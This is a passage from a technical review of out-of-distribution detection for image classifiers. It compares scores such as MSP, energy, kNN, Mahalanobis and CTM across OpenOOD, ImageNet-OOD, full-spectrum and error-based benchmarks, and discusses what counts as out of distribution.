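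A refinement that preserves every strict order leaves AUROC unchanged if the original scores have no ties. If there are ties, breaking them can lower AUROC. Suppose x and y are tied and the refinement ranks x higher. If y is the ID image and x is the OOD image, AUROC for this pair falls from 0.5 to 0.

The argument applies to any two scores that depend only on the image. If kNN and energy rank even one pair of images differently, each is better for some choice of ID and OOD data. This is consistent with Sun and colleagues' theorem, which supports kNN only for OOD data spread evenly over low-density regions. Real collections do not consist of endless copies of one image, so one score may still be more useful than another on photographs, but which one ranks natural images better is an empirical question.

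### Motion on the benchmarks

Wang and Xiao tested the attraction on the OpenOOD v1.5 splits, using ResNet-18s for the smaller data sets and torchvision's older ResNet-50 weights for ImageNet-1K. The table gives AUROC without motion and with the best of 1, 3 or 10 steps. They chose the best number of steps from the test results, which favours motion. The last column gives the kNN results from their appendix.

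| ID data | OOD group | No motion | Best motion | Change | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.59 | 88.95 | +0.36 | 90.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 91.07 | 91.56 | +0.49 | 92.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 79.46 | 79.72 | +0.26 | 80.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 83.41 | 84.01 | +0.60 | 82.40 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 79.44 | 80.22 | +0.78 | 81.57 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 91.18 | 91.29 | +0.11 | 93.16 |
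| ImageNet-1K | near | 66.14 | 64.51 | −1.63 | not tested |
| ImageNet-1K | far | 77.44 | 74.37 | −3.07 | not tested |

Motion improved results by less than one point on the smaller data sets and worsened them on ImageNet-1K, where ten steps lowered AUROC to 60.94% on near OOD and 68.51% on far OOD. The one exception came with a different kernel, the inverse multiquadric. With it, three steps raised far-OOD AUROC from 73.76% to 75.58%, although every number of steps worsened near-OOD results. kNN outperformed the best motion in five of the six cases where both have results.

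The simulation in this experiment was inaccurate because it kept the feature on the sphere but let its momentum point off the surface, which caused large errors in energy. A second experiment corrected this and compared the combined pull with a rule in which only the current winning class pulls. Wang and Xiao used one part of the ImageNet-1K validation data to choose five steps, checked the rule on another part and then applied it unchanged to the other benchmarks.

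| AUROC on validation data | No motion | All candidate classes pull | Winning class pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 71.79 | 65.99 | 72.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.42 | 90.13 | 87.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.26 | 85.38 | 83.84 |
| ImageNet-200 | 88.09 | 86.73 | 87.53 |

The winning-class rule gained 1.14 points on the held-out ImageNet-1K images and lost on all three other benchmarks, in all nine runs. In one CIFAR-10 run, it corrected 0.57% of the pairs and spoiled 2.17%, so AUROC fell by the difference, 1.60 points. The combined pull had failed on ImageNet-1K but was the better rule on both CIFAR benchmarks.

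Wang and Xiao followed 20,205 paths on the three target benchmarks, and the winning class never changed along any path. Features drifting to the wrong class therefore can't explain the losses. It is less clear why the gain failed to transfer, because the networks, the number of classes and some of the OOD images all changed together.

### How much a static score achieves

If motion adds so little, the starting score deserves more attention. Wang and Xiao changed that score step by step, using the ImageNet-1K and OpenImage-O images set aside for tuning in the v1.5 benchmark. FPR95 follows the reversed convention.

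| Score | AUROC | FPR95, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, for comparison | 84.77 | 49.26 |
| Anchor field, no motion | 73.16 | 72.34 |
| Same width for every class | 87.06 | 46.44 |
| One centroid per class, from five anchors | 90.24 | 38.61 |
| Setup-bank centroid, from 12 features per class | 91.19 | 35.36 |
| Setup-bank centroid combined with MSP | 92.02 | 31.58 |

The original anchor field was 11.6 points worse than MSP. Giving every class the same width accounted for most of the recovery. Unequal widths can distort the ranking by making a feature that is farther from its class look more in-distribution than a closer one. With the Gaussian exp(−d²/2σ²), a feature at distance 0.6 from a class of width 0.3 has an affinity of 0.14, while one at distance 0.9 from a class of width 0.9 has an affinity of 0.61.

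Replacing the five anchors with a centroid, their normalised average, added about 3 points. With equal widths, ranking by distance to the closest centroid is the same as ranking by the highest cosine similarity, and the two versions did give identical results. Wang and Xiao also derived a limit on the error from replacing anchors with centroids, but it is too loose to guarantee the order of any pair here, so the evidence for the improvement is experimental.

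CTM, which Nguyen and colleagues proposed in 2023, is another centroid score. It averages the unnormalised features of all training images in a class, so features with larger norms count for more, and then scores a test image by its highest cosine similarity to any class average. On ImageNet-1K, CTM had an AUROC of 95.20% on far OOD, compared with 85.23% for MSP. On near OOD, its AUROC was 75.69%, slightly below MSP's 76.02%. The step-by-step comparison used only OpenImage-O, a far-OOD dataset, so we should not expect the large gains over MSP in that comparison to hold on near OOD.

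kNN's results in the appendix tables are mixed. Among 18 scores, it had the highest AUROC on CIFAR-10 near OOD and the second highest on far OOD. On ImageNet-200 it came fifteenth on near OOD and seventh on far OOD, and CTM beat it on both.

Wang and Xiao give no kNN result for ImageNet-1K, but their MSP values match Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-50 results to two decimal places, so the two papers almost certainly used the same weights and images. CTM would then beat Zhang and colleagues' kNN results by 4.6 points on near OOD and 5.0 on far OOD, while storing one vector per class instead of the whole training bank.

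### Limits of the motion experiments

The ImageNet detectors used five anchors per class, about 0.4% of the training images, and considered only the 20 classes closest to the starting feature, while the CIFAR detectors in the first experiment used 80 per class and all the classes. The first experiment's different results on CIFAR and ImageNet-1K may therefore reflect the anchors as well as the data. A landscape built from more training features could move a feature in better directions.

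The paths were also short, with at most ten steps in the main comparisons. Wang and Xiao did run 120 steps on CIFAR. For the Gaussian field, comparing those averages with the zero-step results suggests a loss of about half a point on CIFAR-10 and a gain of about half a point on CIFAR-100. All the networks were convolutional, and Wang and Xiao leave open whether their near-tie diagnostic works on transformers.

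The experiments do not settle whether paths through a network's layers are useful. The simulated path depends only on the final feature, so it can't separate two images with the same final feature, whereas transition surprise can. The theorem that rules out universal gains also applies to transition surprise, but the losses on ImageNet-1K are not evidence against transition surprise.

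## Experiments that change what counts as out of distribution

Photographs in Places and Textures differ from those in ImageNet both in what they show (a semantic shift) and in how they look (a covariate shift). You can't tell from FPR95 which difference a detector has used.

Suppose one detector responds only to the style of a picture and another only to its class. Both could have an FPR95 of 30% on Places and still behave in opposite ways elsewhere:

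| Share of images accepted | Style detector | Class detector |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 95% | 95% |
| Places photographs | 30% | 30% |
| New classes in ImageNet's style | 95% | 30% |
| Sketches of ImageNet classes | 30% | 95% |

The last two rows tell the detectors apart. They also raise the question of whether a detector should reject a sketch of a dog at all, which depends on what the user wants to find:

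| Image | Find new classes | Catch errors | Notice changed appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph, labelled correctly | accept | accept | accept |
| Dog photograph, labelled wrongly | accept | reject | accept |
| Dog sketch, labelled correctly | accept | accept | reject |
| Dog sketch, labelled wrongly | accept | reject | reject |
| Dandelion in ImageNet's style | reject | reject | accept |

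### New classes in ImageNet's style

*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) assembles 31,807 photographs of new classes with as little covariate shift as possible. The photographs come from ImageNet-21K, so they went through the same collection process as the ID images.

To build ImageNet-OOD, Yang and colleagues removed every class that stands above or below an ImageNet-1k class in WordNet, the hierarchy of concepts behind ImageNet, because classes with different names can still overlap. "Frozen dessert" is not an ImageNet-1k class, for example, but it includes ice cream, which is. They also dropped all organisms because the hierarchy is unreliable there; "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but isn't listed above "cattle". As a result, ImageNet-OOD contains no new animals, like Huang and Li's four sets. Finally, they dropped classes that people can't tell apart in a photograph,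 such as viola and violin. After 20 hours of choosing classes by hand and six hours of checking images, 637 classes remained.

The experiment tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks from torchvision. The table gives the average AUROC for six of these scores, with ordinary ImageNet photographs as the in-distribution (ID) data. OpenImage-O comes from a different photo collection.

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
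|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Largest logit | 87.9 | 80.5 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 |
| kNN | 76.0 | 59.3 |

ViM led MSP by 4.3 points on OpenImage-O, but this lead disappeared on ImageNet-OOD. kNN's deficit to MSP grew from 8.6 points to 20.5. This would be expected if the newer scores had partly been detecting that the images came from a different collection. However, the two sets also contain different classes, so harder classes may explain part of the drop.

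The kNN and Mahalanobis results also depend on the networks. The experiment predates Mahalanobis++, which clearly beat MSP on near OOD in Müller and Hein's survey. One of the survey's two near-OOD sets also comes from ImageNet-21K. Density scores can therefore work with little covariate shift, at least on some networks.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) argue in *ICONIC-444* that ImageNet-OOD is less suitable for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which may have seen its images. They hold the style constant in a different way, by photographing more than 3.1 million objects, mostly food, falling through an industrial sorting machine. The camera, lighting and blue background never change, so a detector trained on 12 kinds of wheat has to recognise other grains, or a piece of glass, from the object itself. After testing 22 post-hoc methods, they conclude that reliable detection remains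 unsolved even for objects very different from the known ones.

### Known classes in a changed style

The opposite experiment keeps the classes and changes the appearance of the images. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) reports this experiment alongside a test with new classes. Open-set recognition is a related field concerned with detecting unknown classes, usually within one image collection. The paper describes an image by its semantic attributes, which determine its class, and its covariate attributes, which can vary without changing the class. For a driving system trained to recognise cars by day, a bicycle is a semantic shift and a car at night is a covariate shift.

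For new classes they used ImageNet-SSB, which has an easy and a hard part. For changed appearance they used ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions to ImageNet photographs, and ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes as art, cartoons and other renditions. The detector was supposed to reject the altered images. These are AUROC values for a ResNet-50:

| Score | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | New classes, easy | New classes, hard |
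|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 64.63 | 80.53 | 80.16 | 75.01 |
| Largest logit | 67.92 | 86.71 | 80.28 | 75.05 |
| Energy | 68.05 | 87.04 | 79.76 | 74.96 |

Energy was 6.5 points better than MSP at detecting ImageNet-R but slightly worse at detecting new classes. When Wang and colleagues added tests on bird photographs, energy led MSP by 2.5 points over four tests of changed appearance and tied with it over four tests of new classes (80.65% against 80.68%). The comparison doesn't include kNN or a density score.

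Wang and colleagues also recorded the strongest activation at four depths of a small ResNet trained on four CIFAR-10 classes. Images of the other six classes produced activations much like those of ID images in the early layers and differed only in later ones. Some OOD sets from other collections, such as house numbers, already differed in the early layers. A trajectory score that includes early layers may therefore detect differences in style more than differences in class, which would fit transition surprise's larger gains on far OOD.

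Yang and colleagues tried to compare the two shifts at equal strength. They split ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 subsets each, based on each image's distance to its nearest ImageNet photograph. They measured these distances with a separate network trained without labels on other pictures. At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct (activation clipping) all detected ImageNet-R better than ImageNet-OOD, and all three differences were statistically significant. The comparison depends on the separate network, though, and another network might give different distances for the two shifts.

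They also tested networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so its scores should not separate ID from OOD images, and AUROC should be about 0.5. It was about 0.5 for ImageNet-OOD, but the scores marked blurry images as OOD and noisy images as ID. Simple image statistics can therefore change these scores without any learned knowledge of classes. This test does not measure how much of the effect remains in a trained network.

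### Counting altered images as known

Zhang and colleagues' full-spectrum test also uses altered images, but a detector should accept them because their classes are known. A high AUROC for ImageNet-R, which counts as a success in Wang and colleagues' test, is therefore a failure in the full-spectrum test.

The OOD images are the same as in the standard v1.5 benchmark. The ID images are the 45,000 validation photographs plus 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, all of ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-V2, a newer sample of photographs of the 1,000 classes. On a ResNet-50, AUROC changed as follows:

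| Detector | Near OOD, standard | Near OOD, full spectrum | Far OOD, standard | Far OOD, full spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 60.79 | 85.23 | 72.32 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 | 62.70 | 90.25 | 83.49 |
| SHE | 73.78 | 61.21 | 90.92 | 83.04 |

GradNorm uses the size of the gradients that an image produces in the network, and SHE compares the image's final feature with those of the training images in each class. Most detectors lost more than 10 points on near OOD.

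MSP handles the altered images badly, which is hard to see from the averages. Altered or resampled images make up 50,000 of the 95,000 ID images, including 30,000 from ImageNet-R and 10,000 from ImageNet-V2. AUROC is an average over ID images, and the ordinary photographs average 76.02%. For the overall AUROC to be 60.79%, the other 50,000 must average about 47%, so MSP ranks them, on average, slightly below photographs of new classes.

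MOS, which sorts classes into broad groups, dropped the least on near OOD, from 72.85% in the standard test to 66.17% in the full-spectrum test. It scored 3.2 points below MSP in the first test and 5.4 points above it in the second. Training with AugMix raised SHE's near-OOD result from 61.21% to 69.66%, the best in the benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues present the full-spectrum results for kNN and density scores only as a chart. Yang and colleagues give figures for a similar test that uses altered images as the ID set and ImageNet-OOD as the OOD set. ImageNet-Sketch consists of drawings of ImageNet classes.

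| AUROC against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Energy | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| ViM | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 |
| kNN | 39.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

With kNN, a sketch of a known class scores higher than a photograph of a new class in only 26.3% of pairs. MSP does better than kNN and the density scores in all three columns, but it is always close to chance.

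### Judging a detector by the classifier's errors

The ResNet-50 labels only 54.35% of the full-spectrum ID images correctly, so the test rewards a detector for accepting many images that the classifier gets wrong. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue that a detector should instead accept any image that the classifier labels correctly, even a blurry one, and reject any image that it mislabels, even an ordinary photograph. Images of new classes always count as errors, because no available label is correct.

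Leaving the mislabelled photographs out of the ID set was enough to reverse a ranking. On a ResNet-50 and Huang and Li's four OOD sets, the FPR95 of MSP was 27.54% worse than GradNorm's with all validation images as ID. With only the correctly labelled images as ID, it was 16.55% better. (Both differences appear to be in percentage points.)

This can happen because the threshold depends on which ID images count. Suppose a classifier labels 760 of 1,000 ID images correctly, and a detector gives the other 240 the lowest scores. To accept 95% of all ID images, the detector must accept 190 of the misclassified ones, along with any OOD images that score as high. If only the 760 correctly classified images count, it needs to accept 722 of them, so the threshold can rise above the scores of all 240 misclassified images. MSP tends to be low when the classifier is wrong, so this change helps MSP more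 than it helps a score that is similar for right and wrong answers.

Across 45 classifiers and eight test sets, Zhu and colleagues found that MSP was comparable to more recent methods and sometimes better. They also found that some methods nearly failed on one network but were the best on another.

Yang and colleagues' results agree. They call this target "failure detection", and their OOD set contains the classifier's mistakes as well as all of ImageNet-OOD. The first column repeats the results for new classes only.

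| Score | New classes only | Failures, ImageNet-1k | Failures, ImageNet-C | Failures, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8 | 86.9 | 80.8 | 76.1 |
| Largest logit | 80.5 | 84.1 | 76.9 | 68.9 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 82.5 | 70.7 | 67.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8 | 65.9 | 57.1 | 58.4 |
| kNN | 59.3 | 55.0 | 51.9 | 52.7 |

The largest logit was 0.7 points ahead of MSP at detecting new classes and 2.8 points behind at detecting failures. Yang and colleagues found that the two scores ranked the ImageNet-OOD images almost identically. The largest logit did better on new classes because it ranked mislabelled ID images higher, whereas a user who wants to catch errors needs those images ranked lower.

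kNN got worse when the mistakes moved to the OOD side, which suggests that on these networks it barely separates the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. A mislabelled dog photograph can lie close to many training features and still be on the wrong side of a class boundary.

An error-based test complicates comparisons between networks because the images the detector should accept depend on the classifier. Two networks therefore face different tests even with the same photographs. The test also groups new classes with ordinary mistakes, so a user looking for new classes would have to separate them afterwards.

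### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object generally to detectors built on ordinary classifiers. Feature scores measure whether an image's features are unusual, and logit scores measure whether the classifier is unsure of the label, but neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution. A classifier trained only to tell cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes a dog from both, so a dog may produce features typical of a truck.

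One experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on images of airplanes, cats and trucks. When the OOD images were dogs, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, little better than chance, because the features of cats and dogs overlapped.

Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled ID and OOD features, to see how much information the features of larger networks contain. They used two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1k. The oracle could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was below 95%.

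In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether Mahalanobis makes good use of the information in the features. They kept only the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD features, choosing the number that gave the best AUROC. Mahalanobis improved by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so a user who doesn't know what the OOD images will look like can't choose the directions in advance.

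Logit scores can misclassify ID images as OOD and OOD images as ID. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so the classifier is unsure of the label even though the image is ID. With only these photographs as ID and ImageNet-OOD as OOD, the logit scores had an AUROC of about 0.6. They were also close to chance on the "striped" category of Textures, where the classifier was as confident as on ID images.

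Li and colleagues extend the criticism to density models with a one-dimensional example. ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0, OOD values one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Ranking by the true ID density means ranking by closeness to 0. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, this gives

$$
\text{AUROC}=\Phi(\sqrt2)^2+\bigl(1-\Phi(\sqrt2)\bigr)^2\approx0.855
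$$

Ranking smaller values as more ID-like gives an AUROC of Φ(√2), or about 0.921. A value of −3 is rare among ID values but even rarer among OOD values, so this ranking correctly accepts it. This better detector corresponds to a density model whose mean is infinitely far to the left, which fits the ID data as badly as possible.

They found a similar conflict with the Mahalanobis score on a ResNet-50. Gradually replacing the score's covariance matrix with the identity matrix made the Gaussian model fit the ID features worse but detect OOD images better.

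If the OOD values in the one-dimensional example had a mean of −2 instead, the density ranking would still have an AUROC of 0.855, while the other ranking's would drop to 0.079. This is a good reason to prefer the density score when we don't know where the OOD data lie. Sun and colleagues' theorem for kNN relies on a similar idea.

The oracle experiment also doesn't establish a limit for every feature-based method, although Li and colleagues treat the oracle's remaining error as irreducible for all of them. The oracle is linear, whereas kNN can follow curved boundaries, so kNN could in principle separate features that no linear boundary can. The result does show that the task is hard for simple detectors.

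Label uncertainty is a poor guide to new classes when ID photographs are ambiguous. But it is close to the right quantity for Zhu and colleagues' purpose, because the classifier may well get an ambiguous photograph wrong.

Li and colleagues found that adding an "anything else" class works for OOD detection only if its training examples resemble the later OOD images. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It classified bottles and cans as unknown but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

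### Detection while conditions change

The full-spectrum test alters only the ID images, but in practice rain or a dirty lens affects images of known and unknown objects alike. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore applied the same 15 corruptions, at the highest severity, to both ID and OOD images. They used a RegNet-Y-16GF trained on ImageNet, and their OOD sets included Huang and Li's four collections.

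Image quality no longer separates the two groups in this design, so a style detector gains nothing from it. Scores that rely on training statistics, such as kNN, Mahalanobis and ViM, fell to an AUROC of about 0.5. The features still contained useful information, because positions along a line between the average ID feature and the average OOD feature separated the groups well under every corruption. Lee and colleagues used the true labels to draw this line. Its direction changed with the corruption, which is why scores based on fixed training statistics failed.

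Their method, DART, estimates the line from the unlabelled images that arrive during use. It splits the first batch into probable ID and OOD images by MSP and averages the features of each group to get two prototypes. It then scores each new image by its distances d_ID and d_OOD to these prototypes:

$$
S(x)=1-\frac{d_{\text{ID}}(x)}{d_{\text{ID}}(x)+d_{\text{OOD}}(x)}
$$

An image at distance 3 from the ID prototype and 9 from the OOD prototype scores 0.75. After each batch, DART splits the images again by this score and moves the prototypes towards the new averages. It does this at several layers and averages the scores.

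On the corrupted images, DART's AUROC was at least 9.04 points higher than that of earlier methods, and its FPR95 was 40.15 points lower. On clean images, its AUROC was 5.10 points higher and its FPR95 was 19.06 points lower. DART partly answers Li and colleagues' objection that nobody can choose the useful directions without OOD data, because it gets that data from the incoming images.

But DART gets information that kNN does not. In the main experiments, half of every batch was OOD, which makes the OOD prototype easy to estimate. DART's splitting rule divides any batch into two groups, so a long run of purely ID images could pull the OOD prototype towards known classes. Lee and colleagues test other proportions in an appendix, and for most uses the results with few OOD images matter more than the gains in the main experiments.

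### Choosing a target for a use

If the goal is to find new categories for a classifier to learn, the test should look for new classes and count altered images of known classes as ID. Otherwise, labellers will spend their time on rejected images of classes the classifier already knows, such as blurred photos of dogs. The ID set should contain the alterations that the system will meet in use, so a test for a sorting machine doesn't need cartoons. MSP and the largest logit are hard to beat on ImageNet-OOD with torchvision's convolutional networks. Yang and colleagues' test and the full-spectrum benchmark both predate Mahalanobis++, so the near-OOD results of Mahalanobis++ on newer checkpoints still need a test with altered ID images.

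When the harm comes from wrong labels, as in medical diagnosis, the error-based test fits best. MSP is the natural first choice there, and any replacement should beat it on the classifier the system will use.

A factory operator may want to know that a camera has gone out of focus before the classifier starts to make mistakes. Sensitivity to appearance helps here, and energy did better than MSP in Wang and colleagues' test. The operator can also average scores over many images. Energy's AUROC of 68% on ImageNet-C is poor for single images, but if the ID and corrupted scores followed bell curves of equal width, their averages would be about 0.66 standard deviations apart. The average score of 100 independent images would have a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations, so the change would be obvious.

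A vehicle may need to do all three: detect nightfall, keep recognising cars in the dark and flag an unfamiliar object. Training for one can make another worse. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of outside images, it became better at detecting most sets of new classes, but its accuracy on altered images of known classes fell by more than 10%.
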